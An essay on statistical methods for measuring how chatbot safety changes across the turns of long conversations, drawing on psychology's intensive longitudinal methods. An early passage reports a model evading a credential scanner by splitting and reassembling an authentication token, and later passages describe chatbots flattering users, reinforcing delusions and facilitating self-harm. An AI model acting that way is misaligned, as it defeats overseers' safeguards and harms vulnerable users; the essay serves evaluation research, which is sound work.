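# Measuring how safety behaviour changes across the turns of a long conversation

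## Long conversations as series of measurements

Developers of AI chatbots train their models to refuse dangerous requests and to steer people in distress towards help, then test whether the training has worked. Many of these tests consist of one message and one reply, but actual conversations can be much longer. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, analysed 202 conversations between four people and ChatGPT, Claude and two other services; the median conversation had 35 exchanges and the longest had 507. A model may answer safely at the third exchange and unsafely at the fortieth, so finding out when and how safety fails requires scoring each reply and analysing the scores as a series.

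OpenAI conceded in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline at the first mention but, after many messages over a long period, give an answer that goes against the safeguards. The company said this happens because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the conversation continues. It did not publish how often this happens or after how many messages.

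In April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described a different way for a long conversation to go wrong, in which a message looks harmless alone but worrying in light of earlier ones. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported changes to the model's training and some results. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in test cases about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases about harm to others. These percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI left out the starting rates, and they don't show where in the conversation the remaining failures occur. In the hotline example, the model gets worse at a task that stays the same, whereas in the 2026 cases the task gets harder because the right answer to a late message depends on earlier ones. Both problems produce unsafe replies late in the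 conversation, so a decline in scores across turns is not enough to tell them apart.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that works alone for hours or days. Limited internal use revealed failures that the existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. In one case, a scanner stopped the model from using an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them while its program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access.

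### Turns, scores and trajectories

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A scenario is the situation, persona and goal that testers use to generate one or more conversations. A score is the grade a human or model judge gives to a single reply. A trajectory is the ordered series of scores from one conversation. A turn-level failure is a single reply that breaks the safety standard under test.

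Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, ran a test that fits these terms well. They drew on 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing a delusion to create 30 fictional personas, and had a language model play each persona through 16-turn conversations with six chatbots. The user's distress rose on a fixed schedule, from casual talk to thoughts of self-harm or of harming others in the last four turns. Another model acted as judge. It scored every reply for, among other things, how far the reply confirmed the delusion (0 to 2) and whether it directed the user to professional or social support (yes or no). Each conversation therefore yields a trajectory of 16 scores on each scale. (Aquilina and colleagues themselves use "trajectory" for the schedule of rising distress, and OpenAI uses it for an agent's sequence of actions.)

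Testers still have to decide which scores count as failures, and their answer may depend on the turn. If confirming the delusion counts as a failure at any turn, fewer than 5% of turns from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 failed in the delusional conversations, against 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53–61% for three smaller models. But omitting a referral to support is acceptable at turn 2, when the user is making small talk, and a failure at turn 14, after the user has disclosed self-harm.

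### Three questions from experience sampling

Psychologists have long collected series of this kind. In experience sampling, people report what they are thinking, feeling or doing several times a day, now usually on a phone. *SEMA3*, a paper on software for such surveys, contrasts these "right now" reports with traditional questionnaires about the past month or about life in general. One of the earliest examples it lists is a study in which nine adults recorded their feelings about once an hour for 30 days. A single safety score for a whole conversation is like the questionnaire about the past month. It may be a fair summary, but it doesn't show which turns were unsafe.

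*What's in a Day?* (de Haan-Rietdijk, Kuppens and Hamaker, 2016) analyses a typical modern data set, in which 95 students at the University of Leuven rated their emotions from 1 to 100 up to ten times a day for a week. Researchers use data like these to answer three main questions.

The simplest question is whether there is a trend. *To center or not to center?*, a methodological paper, associates this question with traditional studies that take fewer than ten measurements per person, often a year apart. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety test of chatbots, applies it to conversations. A language model played a child asking five questions, and the researchers scored each reply and calculated a slope for the decline in quality. Quality often fell over the five turns, even for models that scored high on single questions.

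With more than twenty closely spaced measurements per person, researchers tend to study patterns of fluctuation, especially carry-over, the tendency of a bad moment to make the next one worse than usual for that person. Something similar could happen in a conversation when a model accepts a false premise at one turn and builds on it at the next. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that it does. In the delusional conversations they studied, longer runs of accepted premises went with fewer safety interventions (a correlation of −0.44). Carry-over would produce that correlation, but so would stable differences between conversations, since some may go badly throughout.

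Researchers also check whether a series of measurements shifts abruptly. In *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes*, Smit, Schat and Ceulemans (2022) explain how to monitor one person's measurements for such a shift, such as the onset of depression. They add that some psychological changes are gradual, and their beginning is usually impossible to detect because the new state at first barely differs from the old one. A chatbot might likewise hold a position for twenty turns and abandon it on the next, or give it up gradually.

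Trying to answer one of these questions can distort the answer to another. The usual models of carry-over assume stationarity, meaning that the average, spread and correlations of a series stay the same throughout. Smit and colleagues note that this assumption contradicts the aim of studying change. If a chatbot's safety declines steadily, neighbouring scores will resemble each other even when no reply influences the next, and an analyst who looks only for carry-over will mistake the decline for it. Psychology's three questions also leave out how many turns pass before the first failure, which matters a great deal for safety. AI researchers have borrowed survival analysis from medicine to study this.

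### What takes the place of the person

Measurements in a conversation test are nested, as they are in experience sampling, where moments belong to days and days belong to persons. Turns belong to conversations, and conversations belong to scenarios, which testers run on a model. The basic comparison in *Lost in Delusion* combined 30 personas, three schedules of distress, and a version of each conversation with and without the delusion, for a total of 180 scenarios. Running these on six models produced 1,080 conversations and 17,280 turns. Because all six models received the same scenarios, a hard scenario could lower all their scores, so a fair comparison between models is made scenario by scenario.

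Each conversation is usually treated like one participant, so the number of conversations corresponds to the number of participants. The model generates each reply from the conversation's own history, which separate conversations ordinarily don't share. The comparison is imperfect because a person joins a study with habits and a mood, while a conversation starts empty. The phone prompts in a study also arrive regardless of the person's last answer, but each user message responds to the model's last reply. Testers have the advantage over psychologists of being able to replay a conversation from any turn.

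An analyst may instead treat each scenario as the person and each conversation from it as a day in that person's life. Differences between scenarios then show which situations are dangerous. This requires more than one conversation per scenario and model, because with only one, the analyst can't tell whether a bad result came from the scenario or from chance in that run.

The analysis also needs a level for the conversation, between the turn and the scenario. De Haan-Rietdijk and colleagues simulated ratings from 90 people whose mood differed from day to day but in whom no moment influenced the next. A statistical model without a level for the day still estimated a carry-over of 0.21 from one moment to the next, because the ratings from a bad day all fall below the person's average. When the researchers simulated a true carry-over of 0.15 and made the days differ more, the estimate rose to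 0.55. Pooling the conversations from one scenario can inflate the estimated carry-over between turns in the same way if some conversations went worse than others from the start.

If the model takes the person's place, the question becomes how AI models differ in general. Six models are far too few to answer that, and they are not a random sample. Aquilina and colleagues sensibly compare their six models by name and treat only the personas and conversations as draws from a larger population.

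In data from real users, conversations are also grouped by user. One of the four people in Schessl's collection supplied 79.1% of the exchanges, so the 202 conversations provide less evidence about users in general than 202 conversations from different people would. Since OpenAI's May 2026 update, ChatGPT can draw on short safety summaries of earlier conversations in rare high-risk cases. Conversations linked in this way share some history, which may make a user's conversations even more closely related.

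### Variation, autocorrelation and power

Within-conversation variation is how much scores differ from turn to turn inside one conversation. Between-conversation variation is how much average scores differ from one conversation to another. The Leuven students' ratings of negative emotion varied in equivalent ways. Their usual levels differed from student to student with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 10.60 points, and a single student's ratings differed from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 10.99.

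The intraclass correlation is the share of all variation that lies between the larger units, here the students. It uses variances, which are squared standard deviations:

10.60² / (10.60² + 10.99²) ≈ 0.48

So a little under half of the variation came from some students generally feeling worse than others, and the rest came from changes in how each student felt during the week. *Spotlight on Maternal Perceptions of Child Behavior*, a diary study of mothers, calls measures with a high value "trait like" and those with a low value "state like".

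Schessl calculated a similar share for conversations, using a label that marks manipulative replies, and found that 40.3% of the variation was between conversations. A little of that is an artefact, because carry-over can push a short conversation's average up or down by chance. At the label's typical level of persistence, carry-over alone would account for about 3.5%.

AI researchers also apply the intraclass correlation to repeated runs of the same task. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents questions from GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, up to 64 times each and obtained values from 0.304 to 0.774. The lowest was for GPT-4o with web search on the hardest questions, where about 70% of the variation came from running the same question again. Mustahsan and colleagues illustrate the measure with two agents that are both right 73%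 of the time. The agent with a value of 0.66 mostly succeeds and fails on the same questions in every run, while the agent with a value of 0.30 is much less consistent. In a safety test, the units would be scenarios, and a high value would not by itself show that the model is safe, because a model that fails in the same scenarios every time also gets one.

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. The median autocorrelation from one exchange to the next was 0.35 for Schessl's manipulation label, though the judge had access to its own five previous annotations, which may have made its labels more alike. The autoregressive effect is a coefficient in a statistical model that measures carry-over from one value to the next. Among the Leuven students, it averaged 0.33 in the model without a day level. At that average, a student 10 points above her usual level of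 negative emotion would be about 3.3 points above it at the next prompt and 1.1 points above it at the one after.

Autocorrelation matters even to researchers with no interest in carry-over, because turns that resemble their neighbours provide less evidence than the same number of independent turns. Schessl gives an example with 200 exchanges and a correlation of 0.15 between some measure of the text and a label. If the exchanges are treated as independent, the result looks significant, because a correlation that strong would occur by chance only 3.4% of the time. But if the measure has an autocorrelation of 0.8 and the label 0.33, the 200 exchanges provide only as much evidence as about 117 independent ones, and the chance rises to 11%. In Schessl's own data, 65 associations were significant in a test that ignored all dependence between turns. Only 35 remained significant once the analysis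 accounted for that dependence, mainly by treating whole conversations as the independent units.

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. *The Detection of Acute Risk of Self-injury Project*, a protocol for a study of people seeking treatment, reports simulations indicating that 100 to 120 participants would give a power of at least 0.80 for within-person effects as small as 0.07 to 0.09, even if participants answered only 60% of the regular surveys.

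*Intensive Longitudinal Data Collection Methods in Health Research* warns that every additional prompt burdens participants, so psychologists cannot simply add prompts to gain statistical power. Simulated users do not tire, though extra turns require more computing and judging. But extra turns cannot replace extra conversations when the aim is to estimate a model's average safety, because they reduce only the uncertainty from variation within conversations. Extra conversations also reduce the uncertainty from differences between conversations.

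## How an average can hide failures at particular turns

Suppose testers hold 100 conversations of 20 turns each with a chatbot and find that 200 of its 2,000 replies, or 10%, are unsafe. From that percentage alone, they can't tell whether most conversations contained an unsafe reply or a few conversations contained nearly all of them. They also can't tell at which turns the replies became unsafe.

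### Four patterns with the same failure rate

Four invented sets of conversations all produce this 10%. In the scattered set, every reply has a 10% chance of being unsafe, whatever happened before. In the all-or-nothing set, ten conversations are unsafe at every turn and the other 90 are safe throughout. In the late set, every conversation is safe for 18 turns and unsafe at turns 19 and 20. In the switching set, 20 conversations become unsafe at turn 11 and stay unsafe, while the other 80 stay safe.

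| Set | Unsafe replies overall | Conversations with at least one failure | Failure rate at turn 1 | At turn 11 | At turn 20 | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 10% | 88% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| All-or-nothing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Late | 10% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Switching | 10% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0.44 |

A scattered conversation stays safe for all 20 turns with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so about 88% of scattered conversations contain at least one failure.

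If a fraction *p* of replies fail in conversations of *T* turns, the share of conversations with at least one failure can be anywhere from *p* to *pT* (or 100%, if *pT* is more than 1). The minimum is *p* because a conversation can contain at most *T* failures, and the maximum is *pT* because each affected conversation contains at least one. With a 10% failure rate and 20 turns, the range is 10% to 100%, so the average is almost no help in estimating how many users would receive an unsafe reply.

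Plotting the failure rate turn by turn reveals the late and switching patterns, but the scattered and all-or-nothing sets both give a flat line at 10%. To tell those two apart, an analyst needs to know which replies came from the same conversation. Their hazards then differ. The hazard is the chance of a first failure at each turn in conversations that have not yet failed, and it is 10% throughout in the scattered set but zero after turn 1 in the all-or-nothing set. The intraclass correlation also separates these two sets, but it cannot separate the scattered set from the late set. It is 0 for both because all conversations within each set have the same underlying average.

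Developers would respond to the four sets differently. Ending every conversation after turn 18 would remove all the failures in the late set, but would leave the failure rate in the scattered and all-or-nothing sets at 10%. Microsoft tried a limit of this kind in 2023, after long sessions with its Bing chatbot had drifted from the intended tone. For the all-or-nothing set, it would make more sense to find out what the ten bad conversations have in common.

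The average also depends on how many turns the test runs. A ten-turn test would give a failure rate of 10% for the scattered and all-or-nothing sets and 0% for the other two. If the switching conversations ran to turn 40 and the same 20 stayed unsafe, their overall failure rate would rise from 10% to 15%, even though the model had not changed.

### Abrupt drops and smooth averages

Averaging across conversations at each turn keeps the turns in order, but it can show a gradual decline that didn't happen in any single conversation. Suppose 20 conversations all begin safely. One becomes permanently unsafe at turn 2, another at turn 3, and so on up to turn 20, while the remaining one stays safe. The share of safe replies starts at 100% and falls by five percentage points a turn, reaching 5% at turn 20. Each of the 19 conversations that failed went from fully safe to fully unsafe in a single turn,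 but a chart of the averages would suggest that the model's safety declines slowly.

The same straight line would appear if every conversation became a little riskier at each turn. But many conversations would then alternate between safe and unsafe replies for a while, whereas no safe reply would follow an abrupt drop. In an example this clean, looking at the individual trajectories is enough to tell the two cases apart. This is harder when scores are graded and the judge makes errors.

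In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, used in the ordinary chat window, referred users to outside help at very similar rates over the whole conversation but at different times. A language model played the user in 14 scenarios about conspiracy theories, delusions and pseudoscience. Each scenario ran for 20 turns with each chatbot, once in the chat window and once through the API, the connection that software developers use. Two research assistants graded the replies in all 56 conversations for eight behaviours, including referrals, flattery and reinforcing a delusion. In the chat window, ChatGPT-4o's referrals started high and peaked at turn 4. If a user's distress builds slowly, an early referral may come well before it is most needed.

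Each point on these curves is based on only 14 replies, and the two assistants' grades for individual behaviours correlated at just 0.41, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. Kirgis and colleagues' main measure also averages over severity. Graders rated the strength of each behaviour from 1 to 3, and one reply rated 3 counts as much as three replies rated 1. Test dates can matter too. The same API model behaved in opposite ways in tests two months apart, and an average over both dates would have hidden the difference.

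### Lower scores and less consistent scores

A model's average across repeated runs can also fall for two different reasons. The model may lose the ability to handle certain scenarios at all, or it may still handle them, but less consistently.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) took 600 instructions that a user would normally give in one message, for tasks such as programming and arithmetic, and split each into pieces. In one example, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only in later messages mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. Fifteen models attempted each task ten times with the full instruction and ten times with the pieces. On average, performance was 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces. Putting all the pieces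 into one message removed most of the loss, so the rewording was not the main cause.

Laban and colleagues broke the loss down using two more measures, both calculated for each instruction from the scores of repeated runs. Aptitude is the 90th percentile score, roughly what the model achieves in a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

They illustrate the difference with ten instructions, ten runs of each, and an average of 60%. One model could reach that average by always solving six instructions and never solving the other four. Its aptitude, averaged over the instructions, would be 60 and its unreliability 0. Another model could solve nine instructions in six or seven of their ten runs and never solve the last one, which would give it an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 90. The first model needs to learn something new, but the second can already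 solve nine of the ten instructions, so a user who gets a bad answer from it could reasonably start again.

Most of the decline in the actual experiment came from greater unreliability. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. When the instruction was given in pieces, good and bad runs of the same task differed by about 50 points on average.

Reducing the models' randomness didn't solve this. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 when it received the full instruction at once. When it received the instruction in pieces over several turns, unreliability stayed around 30, even when the simulated user's randomness was also at its lowest setting. Laban and colleagues explain that a tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

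The experiment used tasks with correct answers and did not measure safety. The distinction also applies to safety, since a chatbot might give in to a certain kind of pressure every time or only in some runs. But the percentile measure suits safety less well. If a model fails in 5% of runs of every scenario, the 10th percentile is still a perfect score, and with enough runs its measured unreliability is 0. A 5% failure rate is serious for a chatbot that talks to people in crisis, so testers would do better to report the failure rate for each scenario.

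Laban and colleagues also give each conversation only one final score. These scores show that repeated conversations diverge, but not at which turn.

### From groups to single conversations

Correlations can mislead in the same way as averages. A correlation across individuals may disappear, or even reverse, within each individual. The psychologist Ellen Hamaker illustrates this with typing. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow typists because they have had more practice. But any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual, so telling a slow typist to speed up would be bad advice.

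Peter Molenaar argued in *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science* (2004) that psychologists routinely draw conclusions about individuals from differences between people. Idiographic research instead studies individuals one at a time. His argument is based on ergodicity, a concept from mathematics and physics. A process is ergodic if following one individual for long enough gives the same statistics as measuring many individuals at one moment. This requires that all individuals follow the same process and that the process is stationary, or stable over time.

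Only the scattered set meets both conditions. About 10% of the replies in a very long scattered conversation would be unsafe, and so would about 10% of the replies at turn 7 across many such conversations. The all-or-nothing set is stationary, but none of its conversations has a failure rate of 10%. All conversations in the late set follow the same course, but the chance of failure jumps from zero to 100% at turn 19. The switching set meets neither condition.

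In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (2018), Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus used six studies with repeated measurements to compare statistics calculated across people with the same statistics calculated within each person over time. The averages agreed to some extent, but the variance was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. Researchers who rely on group results may therefore be too confident about any single person.

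There is little reason to expect either of Molenaar's conditions to hold over a long conversation with an AI model. Conversations with one model might seem more alike than people are, because the same model writes every reply, but the scenarios differ and the text the model responds to grows with each turn. It would be safer to test the conditions than to assume them.

In the programming and arithmetic tasks, Laban and colleagues found that conversations in which the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth had an average score of 30.9. When the first attempt came in the last fifth, the average was 64.4. They conclude that answering too early harms performance. They may well be right, but the comparison is between different conversations, and some instructions may be easier and also lead to later attempts.

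Each conversation also ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer. If the researchers measured timing against the turns that actually took place, a correct first attempt would always fall in the last fifth of the conversation. That alone would produce part of the gap. A better test would run the same instruction many times and make the model wait before answering in a randomly chosen set of those runs. The same caution applies to the link Aquilina and colleagues found between accepted premises and fewer safety interventions.

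### What developers and testers publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to cause failures, which makes the result more impressive. But the figure is hard to interpret because the accompanying text doesn't define reliability or give the number of turns.

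If 95% of conversations were safe throughout, 5% contained a failure. If instead 95% of replies were safe, the share of 20-turn conversations with a failure could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, and would be 64% if failures were independent. OpenAI adds that in conversations asking for instructions for self-harm or suicide, the October model's safety "holds up better over long conversations". The 95% figure can't support that claim because it doesn't measure how safety changes over turns.

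The choice of unit can greatly change the measured rate. In the same announcement, OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week.

The detailed scores appeared on the same day in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. The addendum gives one score for each of 13 categories. Each score is the share of outputs in which a grading model found nothing that OpenAI's policies forbid. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the score for mental health rose from 0.273 to 0.926 and the score for emotional reliance from 0.507 to 0.976. These are large improvements on deliberately hard cases, but the addendum has no results by turn. OpenAI had added both tests to its standard checks by the release of GPT-5.1.

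By September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra described the model as much harder to jailbreak (to trick into breaking its rules) than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". It based this claim on OpenAI's own tests and on outside testers, but gave no figures for different trajectory lengths. It also reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These are totals, which would be the same whether the flags came early or late in the tasks.

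Independent testers also tend to score whole conversations. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works with governments and technology companies to counter violent extremism online, created the Elevate benchmark to test how chatbots respond to users who may be moving towards violence. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice cite evidence that safeguards can break down in longer conversations as one reason for the project. But the benchmark gives each conversation a single evaluation, so it can't show when a breakdown occurs.

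In an interview with Jankowicz (2026), *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Rice describes how the team tested 11 chatbots with simulated users, some looking for information and others expressing grievances. A chatbot fails a scenario if most judges fail its conversation. Majority voting is a sensible way to handle disagreement about what counts as a failure. But two judges may agree that a conversation failed while objecting to different replies, and a chatbot that slips once can get the same verdict as one that encourages violence throughout.

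The largest of these projects is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and several universities. They tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. These are aggregate rates too, but the public platform links its scores to the transcripts, so other researchers could score each reply.

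Scoring each reply separately may miss a harmful request that a user has spread over many harmless-looking messages, as Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They recommend assessing whole trajectories. Their paper is a perspective and offers no new data, but OpenAI has described a similar problem. This is a good reason for judges to read the whole history before scoring a reply, but testers would still want a series of scores rather than one verdict, so that they can see at which turn the accumulated answers became dangerous.

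### When an average is enough

An average is enough if testers want to know the total harm and each unsafe reply does the same amount of harm wherever it occurs. For example, a company that sends every unsafe reply to a human reviewer would have 200 to review in each of the four invented sets. The test conversations would still have to be about as long as real ones, or the company's forecast of its review workload could be badly wrong.

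An average also hides less when the failure rate is very low. If one reply in 10,000 is unsafe and conversations last 20 turns, at most 0.2% of conversations can contain a failure. That limit may be all a developer needs to know before releasing a low-risk product, but it doesn't show whether the failures cluster in conversations with the most vulnerable users.

The order of the turns also matters less when each turn is a separate task. Laban and colleagues had two models translate a document, giving them two more sentences at each turn, and found no decline compared with giving them the whole document at once. The models could translate each new pair of sentences largely without the earlier ones. The same may be true of a safety test that puts unrelated requests into one conversation, but when a user gradually builds a delusion or a plan for violence, each reply depends on what came before.

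For long conversations, testers could publish the failure rate at each turn and the share of conversations with at least one failure alongside the average. This takes almost no extra work if they have already scored every reply. Releasing the individual scores, labelled by conversation and scenario, would be better still, because the two summaries can't always show whether a model kept failing once it started or failed only intermittently.

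## Producing the conversations and scoring each turn

A model may be scored as failing more often at turn 20 than at turn 5 because its safeguards have weakened, because the user's messages have become harder to answer safely, or because the judge makes more mistakes with a longer transcript. Whether testers can rule out the last two explanations depends on where they get the user's messages and how they score the replies.

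The user's messages can come from a fixed script, from a user simulator (a language model that plays the user and adapts to the replies), or from logs of real conversations. Testers can also prepare both sides of the conversation history in advance and score only the model's next reply.

### Fixed scripts

In a fixed script, the user sends the same messages in the same order whatever the model replies. So if two models fail at different rates at turn 15, the difference must come from the models, including their own earlier replies, or from chance. Testers can reduce the effect of chance by running the script several times.

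A difference between turns is harder to explain because the messages also differ. In Aquilina and colleagues' partly scripted test, for example, extra failures in the last turns could come from weakened safeguards or just from the scheduled rise in distress.

Testers can separate the two explanations by asking the same dangerous question at different turns, such as 3, 10 or 20. They would choose the position at random for each conversation and fill the earlier turns with harmless talk. Any difference in the failure rate then comes from what preceded the question. Replacing the harmless talk with an equally long build-up to the question would show whether the content of the earlier turns matters as well as their length.

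Scripted user messages fit the conversation less well as it goes on. If the model refuses to name a drug and the next scripted message is "thanks, how much should I take?", the message no longer makes sense, and the model may respond to the confusion. Scripts also can't reproduce harm that develops through the interaction between user and model, because a scripted user doesn't react to what the model says. Dohnány and colleagues, in *Nature Mental Health*, describe feedback loops of this kind, in which a chatbot's tendencies and a user's biases lead each to reinforce the other's beliefs.

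### Adaptive user simulators

In early 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* introduced tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which an adversarial simulated user responds to what the model writes. These tests grade every reply, whereas the older ones graded only the final reply in a fixed dialogue. OpenAI publishes only the share of replies that comply with policy, though it must have a score for each one. It was still using the simulations for its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6.

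When a simulated user adapts to the model's replies, both the model and the simulator contribute to any change in safety across turns. Harder messages can be a result of unsafe replies as well as a cause. If the model partly answers a dangerous question, the user may ask a more specific one, whereas a firm refusal may lead the user to give up or try a milder request.

Take two imaginary models that are equally good at handling any given message. Both fail 20% of hard messages and 2% of easy ones. The first model's early replies encourage the user, so 80% of the messages at turn 10 are hard. The second model's early replies calm things down, and only 20% are hard. Their failure rates at turn 10 are:

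0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%

The first model is more dangerous for this kind of user because of its early replies, not because its safeguards have decayed by turn 10. Adjusting statistically for message difficulty would make the two models look identical and hide the harm those early replies did. Without the adjustment, an analyst might blame the length of the conversation. Both analyses are useful, but they measure different things, and neither isolates the effect of length.

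Simulators can also drift from their intended behaviour during a conversation. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to attack other models because ordinary models often refuse to write harmful requests. They ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded in 26.7% of the conversations, often early on, and in many of the others the model resisted more firmly in later rounds. But the attacker sometimes drifted into cooperative conversation. If its attacks are weaker in round 9 than in round 2, the tested model will look safer in round 9 even if it hasn't changed. Testers should therefore score the simulated user's messages as well as the replies, to check that the attacks stayed as strong as intended.

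Each run of an adaptive test also produces new conversations, which makes small differences between models hard to trust. In the March 2026 results, GPT-5.2 Instant complied with policy in 92.0% of its replies on self-harm. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) listed 97.6% for a model of the same name. OpenAI warns that it tests the latest version of each older model and that results vary. Still, this 5.6-point difference is much larger than the 1.1-point difference between GPT-5.3 Instant (92.4%) and GPT-5.5 Instant (91.3%) in the same May table.

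### Logs of real conversations

Logs show what real users write in conversations longer than those used in most tests. One of the longest logs analysed in detail is from Allan Brooks, a Canadian who spent three weeks in May 2025 convinced by ChatGPT that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Adler (2025), who had previously worked on safety at OpenAI, went through more than a million words of the exchange in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. He applied classifiers (models that label text) that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed and released in March 2025.

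In one sample of 200 ChatGPT messages, the classifiers labelled more than 85% as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*). Adler told Nolan (2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*) that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem but had not connected them to the rest of its safety system.

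These percentages are a strong reason to run such classifiers while conversations are in progress. Because they are averages, they don't show how ChatGPT's behaviour changed over the three weeks. Scoring evenly spaced samples from the whole transcript would show that, and running the classifiers on ordinary conversations would show how unusual 85% is. Even then, a trend in this one log could not be attributed to the model alone, because Brooks's beliefs, his questions and ChatGPT's replies all developed together.

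A larger study has the same difficulty with cause and effect. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a version of Gemini 3 label every message.

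Messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Moore and colleagues say that such messages could promote heavy use or result from it. Their method makes it especially hard to tell which, because it compares messages at the same relative position in a conversation. Halfway through, for example, the number of messages remaining is half the total. The result therefore mainly shows that romantic messages occur in longer conversations.

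Length causes another problem in logs because users decide when to stop. For example, 80 conversations might have a 1% chance of failure at every turn and end after 10 turns, while 20 have a 10% chance and last 50 turns. The average failure rate would then be 2.8% at turn 5 and 10% at turn 30, although no conversation became riskier. An analyst can avoid this by following only the conversations that reached turn 30 and comparing their early and late turns. The median conversation in the harm logs had 14 messages, so this comparison would exclude most conversations.

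The most serious events are also rare. Only 69 messages in the logs expressed suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of them, or roughly seven. Seven cases are too few to break down by turn.

### Prepared histories

Testers can construct such rare situations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes tests that are typically very long conversations in which the earlier turns contain bad replies from past models. The new model writes the next reply, and OpenAI scores only that reply.

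Every model continues from the same text, so differences in the scores come from how the models respond to that history. A single test of this kind does not measure how a model's behaviour changes across turns. To measure that, testers can cut the history at turns 5, 10 and 20 and have the model continue from each cut. The user's latest message differs at each cut, as it does in a script, so it is best to end every version with the same message.

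Testers can also make two copies of a conversation history that differ in one reply. For example, one copy has an unsafe reply at turn 8 and the other has a safe one. If the model fails more often at turn 9 after the unsafe reply, that reply caused the difference. This is much stronger evidence of carry-over than a correlation between the scores of neighbouring turns.

A prepared history can put a model in situations that it would rarely reach by itself. A model that never confirms a delusion at turn 2 may still handle turn 20 badly after another model has confirmed one for 19 turns. OpenAI calls its tests with prepared histories closer to a "worst case" and reports separate measurements from real use. The two sometimes disagreed. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883 in the prepared tests, lower than the October version of GPT-5 Instant at 0.944, while early measurements from real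 use pointed to a slight improvement. OpenAI had low statistical confidence in that improvement because bad replies are rare in real use.

### Branching from a single turn

An ordinary test conversation yields one reply per turn, which is either safe or unsafe. A safe reply doesn't show whether the chance of failure was 1% or 60%. Branching, in which testers sample several replies from one history, gives an estimate of that chance:

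1. Run a conversation up to the user's message at some turn, say turn 12, and save the whole history.
2. Have the model reply to that exact history many times, with the same settings and the usual amount of randomness.
3. Score each reply and divide the number of failures by the number of replies.
4. Continue the conversation from one of the replies and repeat the procedure at turn 13.

If 4 of 20 replies at turn 12 are unsafe, the estimated chance of failure at that turn, given that history, is 20%. The standard error is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 20, or about 9 percentage points. With 100 replies, it falls to 4 points. Finding no failures in 20 replies is weak evidence of safety, since a true failure rate of 14% would produce that result 5% of the time.

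A language model can answer the same conversation history again without any trace of its previous attempt, provided that the testers use the same version of the model and restore everything it had access to, including any stored memories. Psychologists can't do this with people. If a researcher asks a student how she feels and then asks again, she remembers the first time. To estimate how likely her first answer was, the researcher has to combine answers from different moments or different people and assume that they are alike.

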